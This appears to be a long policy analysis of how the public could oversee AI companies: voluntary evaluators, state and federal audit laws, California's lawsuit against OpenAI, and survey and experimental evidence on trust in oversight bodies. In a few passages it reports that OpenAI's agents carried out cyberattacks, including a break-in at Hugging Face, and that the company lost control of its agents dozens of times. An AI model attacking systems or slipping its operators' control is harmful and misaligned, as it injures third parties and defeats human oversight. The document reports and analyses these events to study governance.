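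The outside body's charter could borrow a rule that Congress wrote for the default councils in Alaska. When a joint association of industry and government rejects or substantially changes a council's recommendation, it must explain why in writing within five days. An AI company under such a rule could still ignore advice, but it would have to give its reasons while people were still paying attention. Publishing those reasons would let others judge them.

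Timing is a more serious difficulty. The Oversight Board rules on posts that Meta has already removed or left up, and Meta can usually reverse the mistake. Once a company has released a model, criminals may use it within hours, and if the company has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies. An overseer would need to see the evidence before release and have the power to delay a launch for a short, fixed period while it examined a problem. None of the six bodies has held this power over a company's main product. The Alaskan council has pressed since 2019 for proof that the liner works, which shows that a purely advisory body could do little about a model that goes on sale next month.

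Companies also have little reason to create such a body before they need one. Meta founded the Oversight Board in response to several crises, and Alyeska agreed to fund citizen oversight only after the spill. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to act before a catastrophe, but a company that did so voluntarily would accept delays that its competitors could avoid. It would also write the charter itself and could leave out the powers it expected to find most inconvenient.

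## The case for representing the public through law instead of company invitations

Supporters of representation through law argue that an AI company can withdraw any seat it grants on a safety review, whereas a legislature can require every large developer to admit inspectors. Regulators can set the standard inspectors apply, and courts can punish companies that fail to meet it. In their view, the public already has representatives because it elects lawmakers and some of the officials who enforce the law. Even able outsiders lack that mandate if a company picked them.

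In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) starts from Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. She replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. She objects for the same reason to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate incident reports and testing before release. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the AI companies' body has no government regulator overseeing it, and Austin argues that FINRA works only because it has one, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

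People who hold this view want more than government involvement. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to plan how the government might vet new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that the companies would help design their own review, and that the review might have no power to stop a release. She wants a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits to test models and publish the results, using their own computers and funding from government and philanthropy. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and most people able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them, so a law that requires independent testing will achieve little unless independent testers have the computers and staff to do it.

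These demands predate the present programmes. Twelve organisations and researchers who attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 called for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures" in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. They wanted laws on independent testing, legal liability for harm, and access for evaluators on terms set by regulators and researchers. They also pointed out that the organisers had invited few civil-society groups, and that those few could not speak for all the communities AI affects.

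### The participation-washing argument

Many in this camp fear that company invitations do harm as well as being inadequate. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company invites outsiders to advise it or examine its models.
2. The outsiders get no power over what the company decides.
3. The company borrows their credibility by citing their involvement as a sign that it is responsible.
4. Voters and lawmakers feel reassured and press less hard for binding rules.

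The first two steps have good evidence behind them, including the reviews of academic projects that Kallina and her colleagues describe and Axon's failure to consult its ethics board about armed drones. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have real power because they can publish findings, but none of them can stop a release.

The documented examples of the third step involve audits and tests more than seats on committees. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Clearview faced lawsuits over how it had obtained its photographs of people's faces, which the accuracy claim did not address. The paper also criticises HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, for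 its handling of an audit by an outside consultancy. It argues that HireVue could shape what the public learned because it controlled publication. These cases show companies trying to gain credibility from outside organisations, but not how many people were persuaded.

Nobody seems to have tested the fourth step directly, and the events of late 2026 count against a strong version of it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its agreements with four outside evaluators. In polls that autumn, after the White House Accord, majorities still favoured regulation. The civil-society groups at the 2023 summit had also used their invitation to demand laws. Pressure for regulation might have been even stronger without the voluntary schemes, but public alarm about AI attacks also surged, so the two effects are hard to separate.

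A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Lawmakers have limited time, and a company's lobbyists can cite a voluntary scheme when a hearing turns to compulsory audits. That could delay a bill even if the scheme changed no voter's mind.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. From January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year.

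Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. This right is the main advance on the voluntary programmes, where evaluators see only what they negotiate access to. The company can still require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes.

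The Act does much less to set a standard. Each company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether it has done so. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities, but the company decides how much risk is too much. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives expert help with biological weapons, while another promises only to hold a meeting about it. If both released such a model without delay, the first could fail the audit, while the second could pass as long as it had held the meeting.

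The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those interests allow. If the attorney general asks for the report, the company may provide a redacted version. A private auditor could therefore see more than the attorney general, who enforces the law.

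No member of the public has a seat in any of these processes. Anyone can tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over an AI model that injures someone. Officials must review companies' incident reports, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

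The Act also bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes this as one of the features that distinguish the Act from the California and New York laws it otherwise follows closely. An Illinois city council therefore could not halt a developer's work the way Cambridge's council halted genetic research in 1976.

### California, New York and the European Union

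California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set up a way of designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, on the same condition as in Illinois. The Office of Sen. McNerney, who sponsored the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

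The agency must convene working groups on the standards and include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety in them. It should consult others "as appropriate", who may include labour, consumer and civil-society organisations. The law guarantees places only for the industry and specialists, so anyone else needs an invitation from the state.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that lawmakers relaxed one safeguard. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are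 taking part in the audit, so an auditor could in principle apply as soon as their work on it ends. A separate rule against relationships that would impair an auditor's independence may cover the worst cases.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act relies on developers' own disclosures and has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same approach in California's main law on frontier models and in parts of the European Union's AI Act.

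The European law does, however, give officials a power that the American state laws lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. The experts work for the Commission, so the company doesn't choose or hire them. Civil-society groups have seats on an advisory forum, but the forum doesn't evaluate models.

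| Law | Outside reviewer | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public | Seat for the affected public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual auditor, compulsory from 2028 | The company | A summary and a redacted report | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State-designated verifier or registered auditor; the company need not hire one | The company, if it wants a review | Details of auditors and criteria for verifiers; audit reports go to the company | None; the state may consult civil society |
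| New York RAISE Act | None required | Not applicable | The developer's own disclosures | None |
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission chooses, and the experts work for it | The evaluation can stay confidential | None in evaluations |

None of these laws gives the people at risk a place in the review. Supporters say the laws still represent the public because elected lawmakers wrote them and officials enforce them in the public's name. This is weaker representation than the community seats on American biosafety committees provide.

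### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would go further than any of the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers and would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would have to undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

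The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by keeping its own promises. Using a verifier would also give private specialists much of the decision that supporters of lay membership want to share with the public.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. One dispute is over state laws. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would have put the Illinois audit in doubt. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the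 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of the month. The bill was in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* was last updated, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

### California's suit against OpenAI

While Congress debated new powers, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws that predate modern AI. His suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models, in breach of the state's consumer protection law. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering or obstructing the public at large. He wants a judge to order the company to change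 its practices and give up any profits from them, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

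California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is already relevant to the claim that only public authority can compel access. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about at least 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents.

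If that account is accurate, an official with legal powers learned less in nearly two months than METR and Redwood learned in three weeks at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI had no reason to fear that METR and Redwood would sue, but an official gathering evidence for a possible lawsuit can expect the company's lawyers to read every page before the company hands it over.

But Bonta can ask a judge to enforce his demands, and his lawyers can seek internal documents and question employees under oath during the case. If a company refuses an embedded evaluator's request, the evaluator can only report the refusal. Invitations may therefore produce information sooner, but legal powers are more useful for getting the information a company most wants to withhold.

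### Delay, capture and people abroad

Critics say that law is too slow for AI. The first compulsory audits in Illinois will come about 18 months after the governor signed the Act, and California's register may take until 2029. AI companies will release several generations of models in that time. Some laws never take effect. Utah's bill on frontier models passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the challenges to it (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

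Supporters can answer that existing law allowed a faster response, since Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face without waiting for a new statute. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and supporters promise to protect people before it happens.

Another reply is that companies can influence officials as well as advisers. California has a large financial stake in the industry it regulates. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, though civil-society groups had earlier considered him too lenient. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says that a coalition of more than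 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him in May to reopen the deal that had let OpenAI restructure. The coalition had no power to reopen the deal itself.

Austin is equally worried about federal officials. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson is investigating several AI companies, and President Trump has also appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relationship with them. An official in both roles could use the investigation to win the companies' cooperation on other matters, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

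Elections can change who holds these powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that many of the incoming committee chairs promised to investigate technology companies. A later election could reverse that. Supporters regard this as a strength because voters can replace officials if they dislike how those officials treat AI, but they can't replace a company's directors. An evaluator planning a five-year programme might still prefer a contract that doesn't depend on who wins elections.

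Representing the public through law does the least for people in other countries. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophe partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, with no limit on where they occur. But a family in Nairobi can't vote for the attorney general who alone enforces it. They may be able to sue a company after an accident, if they can afford to and can prove what caused it, but they would have had no say in whether the company took the risk.

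### Voluntary schemes as a trial run

Voluntary participation can also help prepare for a legal duty. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but, as OpenAI points out, none exist yet for embedded evaluations. METR and Apollo are now learning how long an audit takes, which records matter and how to redact a report without making it useless, and legislators can copy what works. Voluntary trials can also show where compulsion is necessary. If several companies refuse private interviews with staff, for example, lawmakers will know that the law has to require them.

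Companies may treat the terms of the trial as the most that any law should require. Regulators will look to existing practice, as California's law directs its agency to do, and the companies negotiated much of that practice. METR and GovAI have reduced this risk by publishing the terms they think evaluators should have, so lawmakers can compare them with the terms companies have accepted.

### Where law and the other three positions fit together

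Law could remove the main weakness of each other arrangement. A legislature could let a regulator assign evaluators to companies, so that no company could drop a strict one. It could reserve seats for affected people on review committees, as federal rules already do in biology and medicine. It could also secure funding for a standing outside body, as federal law helps to do for the citizens' council in Alaska. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and the state sets the amount.

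Regulators would also benefit from outsiders who need nobody's permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had the authority and data to measure whether facial recognition software worked equally well for different groups, but it tested the software for years without doing so. It began measuring this after independent researchers published a study called Gender Shades. Raji and colleagues recount that the agency found some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

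The positions conflict when a company receives legal protection in return for accepting outside review. An early version of California's verifier law would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model. Legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped it. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a company can tell a jury that independent experts examined its model, and the injured person's lawyer can ask who chose the experts and what they were not allowed to see.

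## Whether outside participation raises public trust

Most Americans distrust AI companies and want someone independent to check their work. The closest experiment gives little support to the idea that a company would gain trust by letting outsiders in, though many of the organisations whose guidance Kallina and her colleagues read expected it to. Researchers told some Americans that a civilian board had looked into a case of alleged police misconduct, and told others only what the police chief had decided. On average, the board made the investigation seem no fairer, and when it disagreed with the chief, people trusted the chief less. Other experiments found more favourable results for institutions that answer to citizens or rely on independent experts, but none tested putting an outsider inside an AI company.

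### Distrust of the companies, and support for independent checks

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. The poll came out the day after the White House Accord and before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their agreements with embedded evaluators. It is a useful baseline, but it can't show how people reacted to the Accord or the agreements.

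YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each scored 20%. Independent experts scored far higher than the rest, at 43%, but that was still less than half.

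Americans once had more confidence in tech companies than in the federal government to manage AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI in the public's interest, against 26% for the federal government. The 41% can't be compared directly with the later survey's 15% because the two surveys asked different questions. The change in ranking is more informative, since by late 2025 AI companies ranked below the federal government. The 2018 respondents also trusted each named big company less than tech companies in general, which suggests that a question about "the industry" can overstate trust in individual companies.

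More recent surveys show no recovery. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year. The question covers all businesses that use AI, not only those that build it. Greater use of AI doesn't seem to raise trust much either. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults, found that people were using AI much more than a year earlier, but their trust in it stayed low and largely unchanged.

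Independent checks, by contrast, are popular. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how the most powerful systems develop. Its respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies. This poll deserves some caution because it comes from a campaign group, but the order is close to the one in the survey Anthropic paid for.

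In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

Support for independent oversight looks weaker when people have to choose between it and other measures. Anthropic asked respondents to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. "Independent watchdogs with real power" drew 29%, compared with 47% for holding companies legally liable for harm and 44% for putting safety before growth. Because the question made people prioritize, those who didn't pick watchdogs may still want them. But the results suggest that many people who would welcome an outside evaluator care more about whether a company pays for the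 damage it causes.

### Why support for oversight does not show that it works

People who want outsiders to take part in AI companies' safety reviews may not yet trust those companies. A review that finds no problems may raise their trust, but one that finds serious problems would probably lower it. We can't predict which will happen from a poll on whether people want outside participation, because respondents answer before there are any results.

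Actual outside reviews may also be weaker than the ones described in polls. A respondent who approves of "independent experts" probably doesn't picture experts whom the company selected, who can't read its internal messages, and whose report the company may redact. Respondents might approve less if they knew those details.

American policing shows that public support for outside oversight can far exceed its effect on trust. Civilian review boards bring people from outside the police into the investigation of complaints against officers. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 68% of Americans favoured boards with moderate powers and 60% favoured boards with strong ones. Support outweighed opposition in every state. The researchers tested whether telling people about a board made them think better of the police,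 as it should have if popularity were enough.

### The police experiment

In late August 2024 the researchers recruited 2,503 American adults through Prolific, with the sample matched to the national population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read a short fictional account of an investigation into Officer Jones, a 12-year veteran who was trying to serve an arrest warrant. Depending on the version, Jones had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun. Department policy allowed each of these under some conditions, so the facts alone did not settle whether Jones had done wrong.

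The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six versions of what happened next. In two versions, the account ended with Police Chief Smith announcing that Jones had acted appropriately or inappropriately. In the other four, the local civilian review board also investigated, and either agreed or disagreed with the chief. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the allegations had been "investigated fairly". They also rated whether they trusted the chief, and the board if there was one, to decide similar cases fairly in future.

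Having a board raised the fairness rating by 0.027 points, with a standard error of 0.045. The true effect probably lies within roughly two standard errors of that estimate, between a loss of 0.06 points and a gain of 0.12. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely in a setting like this one, but a small one is possible. The board agreed with the chief in only about half of the cases that mentioned a board, because the researchers made all six versions equally likely. A real board that agreed more often might raise the rating somewhat more.

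The effect varied with how people felt about the police. Among people who strongly disliked the police, a civilian oversight board made the investigation seem fairer. Among people with warm feelings towards the police, it made no difference or slightly lowered their rating. Civilian oversight seems to reassure some of the people it is meant for, but they are a minority, and the rest of the public had fewer doubts to begin with.

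The effect on trust in the chief depended on whether the board backed the chief's verdict:

| Chief's verdict on the officer | Board's verdict | Trust in the chief, compared with hearing the chief's verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Acted appropriately | Agrees | +0.12 (not statistically significant) |
| Acted appropriately | Disagrees | −0.35 |
| Acted inappropriately | Agrees | No significant change |
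| Acted inappropriately | Disagrees | −0.41 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that when the chief punished an officer whom the board would have cleared, trust in the chief fell by at least as much as when the board was the stricter of the two, although the chief could hardly have seemed to be covering up for a colleague. People may have thought the chief had treated the officer unfairly, or they may have taken any conflict as a sign that the system was unreliable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, an overseer can reduce trust in the institution it oversees even without exposing leniency.

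The researchers divided people by party, by race and by feelings towards the police, and found no group in which the board's agreement significantly raised trust in the chief. Someone who dislikes the police may accept that an investigation was fair because outsiders took part, but still expect the chief to get the next one wrong.

Disagreement also lowered trust in the board. Trust was 0.15 points lower when only the board found misconduct than when both it and the chief cleared the officer, and 0.38 points lower when only the board cleared the officer than when both found misconduct. Liberals trusted the board more when it found misconduct and the chief did not, while moderates and conservatives trusted it less. When only the board cleared the officer, strong conservatives approved and most other people did not.

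People mostly sided with whichever body had reached the verdict they preferred, and neither Democrats nor Republicans consistently favored the civilian oversight board or the police chief. When the board found misconduct and the chief did not, 69% of Democrats agreed with the board and 61% of Republicans with the chief. When the verdicts were reversed, 70% of Democrats agreed with the chief and 66% of Republicans with the board.

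The largest gain in trust in the experiment came from admitting fault, not from involving outsiders. Chiefs who found that their own officer had acted wrongly earned 0.42 points more trust than chiefs who cleared the officer. Almost all of the gain came from Democrats, while Republicans' trust barely changed. An institution may therefore improve its reputation more by admitting a fault than by having someone else confirm that it did nothing wrong. The comparison with AI is loose, however, because a chief who disciplines an officer is condemning a subordinate, while an AI company that admits to a dangerous release is condemning a decision its own leaders made.

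### How often the overseer would have to agree

These estimates allow a rough calculation of when oversight pays off for the chief. Suppose the chief clears a series of officers and the board agrees in a share *a* of the cases. Each agreement adds 0.12 points of trust and each disagreement takes away 0.35, so the average change is:

0.12*a* − 0.35(1 − *a*) = 0.47*a* − 0.35

The chief breaks even on trust when *a* equals 0.35/0.47, or about 74%. If the board agrees in half of the cases, trust falls by about 0.12 points on average. If it agrees in nine out of ten, trust rises by about 0.07. Even if the board always agreed, trust would rise by only 0.12 points, about a third of the 0.35 points lost after one disagreement.

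The 74% break-even rate is imprecise because the gain from agreement is uncertain. Schiff and colleagues planned for 3,000 participants but could afford only about 2,500. The 0.12 figure comes from comparing two of the six versions, with roughly 830 people in total, so the study could easily have missed a small gain. The data are compatible with anything from no gain to about 0.25 points. If the gain were 0.25 and the loss stayed at 0.35, the break-even rate would drop to 58%. If there were no gain, a single disagreement would leave the chief worse off. When the chief finds misconduct, agreement brings no measurable benefit, so the board can only harm the chief's standing.

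A board that always agrees with the police chief protects the chief's reputation but provides no check, and people may eventually notice. If the board often disagrees, it may be doing its job well, but it lowers trust in the police and perhaps in itself. Schiff and colleagues think this dilemma helps explain why police leaders resist civilian oversight even though the public likes it.

The dilemma is milder for an institution that is usually right. Suppose a chief clears 100 officers and 20 of those decisions are wrong. A good board catches 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly objects to 5% of the correct ones. It therefore endorses 76 of the 80 correct decisions and four of the 20 wrong ones. The board agrees with the chief 80% of the time, so the chief gains slightly more public trust than they lose. Its endorsement is also informative, because 95% of the decisions it endorses are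 correct, compared with 80% of all the chief's decisions.

If the same board oversaw a worse chief, who made 40 wrong decisions in every 100, it would endorse 57 of the 60 correct ones and eight of the 40 wrong ones, or 65% in total. That is below the break-even rate, so trust would fall, as it should. The board would have done equally careful work in both cities. A company that objects to outside review because it might lose trust is partly admitting that it doubts its own decisions.

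News coverage could undermine this fairly reassuring result. Suppose an evaluator supports 90 of an AI company's 100 safety claims and rejects ten. If journalists report every rejection but only one in ten endorsements, the public will hear about nine agreements and ten disagreements. Readers would think the evaluator agrees with the company less than half the time, and the company would lose trust despite its good record. Publishing every claim with its verdict would correct this impression only for people who looked up the list.

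### A single story and years of experience

Participants in the experiment read one paragraph about a city they had never heard of. They did not know how the board chose its members, whether it had been right before or what reasons it gave. When two unfamiliar bodies contradict each other, a reader has little basis for deciding which to believe and may reasonably trust both a bit less. Residents who have watched a board for ten years, however, know whether its objections are usually justified.

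A board's past objections can also make its later agreement more credible. If it has criticised the police five times and been right, residents have some reason to believe it when it clears an officer. The experiment could not test this because each participant saw only one case. The 12% of participants who said their own community had a board provide weak evidence for it. They rated the investigation as fairer when a board took part, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and they might differ from other people in ways unrelated to the board.

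Longer experience could equally reduce trust. People who expect a board to change how the police behave will be disappointed if it doesn't, and a board with no effect on conduct can improve trust only by appearance. Some evidence suggests that boards don't change conduct. Schiff and colleagues cite one study of major American cities that found no significant change in killings by officers, racial disparities in enforcement or the share of crimes solved after the cities adopted boards. Another found no link between boards and arrests, crime or the use of force. Many boards have narrow powers, so these results don't rule out an effect from stronger ones.

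The reasons for a disagreement matter as well as the verdict. In the police experiment, a disagreement consisted of one sentence reporting that the board had "instead" reached the opposite conclusion. An embedded evaluator would normally explain the objection, and the company could reply or correct the fault before anyone published anything. OpenAI says it made such corrections after METR and Redwood's exercise. The police experiment didn't test a case in which the outsider finds a fault and the institution accepts it, so it can't show whether the flaw would alarm people or the repair would reassure them.

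### Citizens, experts and politicians

Other experiments concern whom an institution should answer to. Being accountable means explaining one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied accountability for AI that helps governments make decisions, where so many people contribute to the outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. They used invented cases in a three-by-three design that varied who had to explain the decision and who judged the explanation.

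Participants thought it more legitimate to give the explanation to citizens than to political leaders or experts. They also preferred that people, rather than the AI system, answer for a decision, and preferred the officials who operate a system to the developers who build it. So even an AI company that is willing to explain itself may seem a poor substitute for the public servant who chose to use its product.

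A preregistered experiment points in a similar direction. *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?* (2024) tested a representative sample of 1,574 people in the Netherlands. People saw government organisations as more legitimate if those organisations had to account for themselves to citizens, but accountability to politicians made no difference.

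The Dutch researchers also compared people whom a decision favoured with people it went against. The pattern was much the same for both groups, though accountability mattered slightly more to the people it went against. This is encouraging for supporters of participation, because people who got what they wanted consent easily. The hardest people for an AI company to persuade will be those who bear the risks of a release and gain little from it.

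Experts do better in American research on government agencies. Feinstein's 2024 law review article *Legitimizing Agencies* reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants, each of whom read about one policy and rated its legitimacy from one to seven. Some read that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, had banned most loans with interest above 36% a year. Others read about limits on truckers' working hours or a decision to relax controls on air pollution from power plants. Using three agencies reduced the chance that the results would reflect opinions of just one of them. To check for partisan bias, Feinstein also told most participants whether the policy dated from the Trump or the Biden administration.

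In the version that stressed expertise, participants read that the agency could not hire or punish staff for their political views, and that its experts had written both the policy and a technical report explaining it. In the version that stressed participation, the agency invited public comments, spent months considering them, and published a reply explaining why it rejected the ones it disagreed with. A third version described the president's control over the agency. Some members of the comparison group read a neutral passage about how agencies make rules, which helps rule out the possibility that any extra detail would have raised the ratings.

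Expertise consistently made the policies seem modestly more legitimate. Public participation may also have helped, but many of those results were not statistically significant. The president's involvement had no consistent effect. Feinstein also found that people could distinguish a legitimate policy from one they supported, so the ratings did not just reflect their views on payday loans.

Feinstein tested a fairly limited form of participation. Lenders, business leaders, consumer groups and religious groups could send comments, but none had a seat or a vote. Sherry Arnstein would have called this consultation. The weak results are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to lay members who helped make the decision, or to the citizens' assemblies that some reformers propose.

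### Why the results seem to conflict

Wang and the Dutch researchers found that answering to citizens makes an institution more legitimate, while Feinstein found the clearest benefit from experts. These findings are compatible because examining a problem and judging someone's explanation of it are different jobs. A patient may want a surgeon to operate and still expect the hospital to explain itself to patients if the operation goes wrong. The polls fit this reading, since they show that Americans prefer independent experts for testing AI models but don't show who Americans think should hear the results and demand changes.

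The police experiment was also the only one of these studies to show people an overseer contradicting the body it oversaw. The Dutch participants considered an arrangement for holding an organisation to account, and Feinstein's participants read about an agency that had listened to the public and then gone ahead. People view oversight more favourably as an arrangement than when the overseer disputes what the institution has done, just as they view it more favourably in polls than in practice.

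The researchers also measured different opinions. Wang, Feinstein and the Dutch team asked about legitimacy. Schiff and colleagues asked separately whether an investigation was fair and whether people would trust the chief in future, and the two answers differed among people who disliked the police. An AI company may need only a process that its critics consider fair if it wants them to accept a release, but it needs people to trust the company itself if it hopes to sell more products.

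National politics probably explains some of the difference. Americans' views of the police follow party lines closely, and every verdict in the experiment pleased one party's voters more than the other's. A dispute about a Dutch government organisation may not divide people the same way. None of the studies tested the same arrangement in both countries, so how much nationality matters remains a guess.

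Two European experiments come closer to the choices that designers of AI oversight face. Both are conjoint experiments, in which people compare invented institutions that differ in several features at once. Researchers use many such comparisons to estimate how much each feature matters. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 people in Spain different versions of a European Union regulator. They varied whether the agency's decisions were binding and which groups, including stakeholders, sat on its management board and its ethics review committee. This design could show whether people value outsiders more on the board, which decides, or on the committee, which advises, and whether they still value outsiders when the agency's decisions aren't binding.

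Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026), in *Designing for trust*, compare forms of stakeholder involvement in AI regulation among people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. They assume that most people can't evaluate an AI system themselves and must rely on someone who can. If so, people's opinions of the overseer could matter more than their opinions of the technology. Both abstracts describe the experiments without giving results, so neither can settle the argument yet.

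### From police chiefs to AI companies

AI companies start with less public trust than the police. In June 2026, 45% of Americans expressed confidence in the police and 20% in large technology companies (Gallup, 2026). Since civilian boards reassured people who strongly disliked the police, outsiders at an AI company might reassure a larger share of the public. This reading of the police experiment is plausible, and it is the most hopeful one for supporters of outside participation.

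It also has two weaknesses. The boards persuaded sceptics that an investigation was fair without making them trust the chief, so a company could admit outside reviewers and still be disliked. And people who distrust a company may also distrust anyone it invites in. The police experiment described the board as local and civilian but did not mention who had appointed it. Participants might have reacted quite differently to the board's agreement if they had been told that the chief had picked its members and could decline to renew their contracts, which is much closer to the position of an embedded evaluator today.

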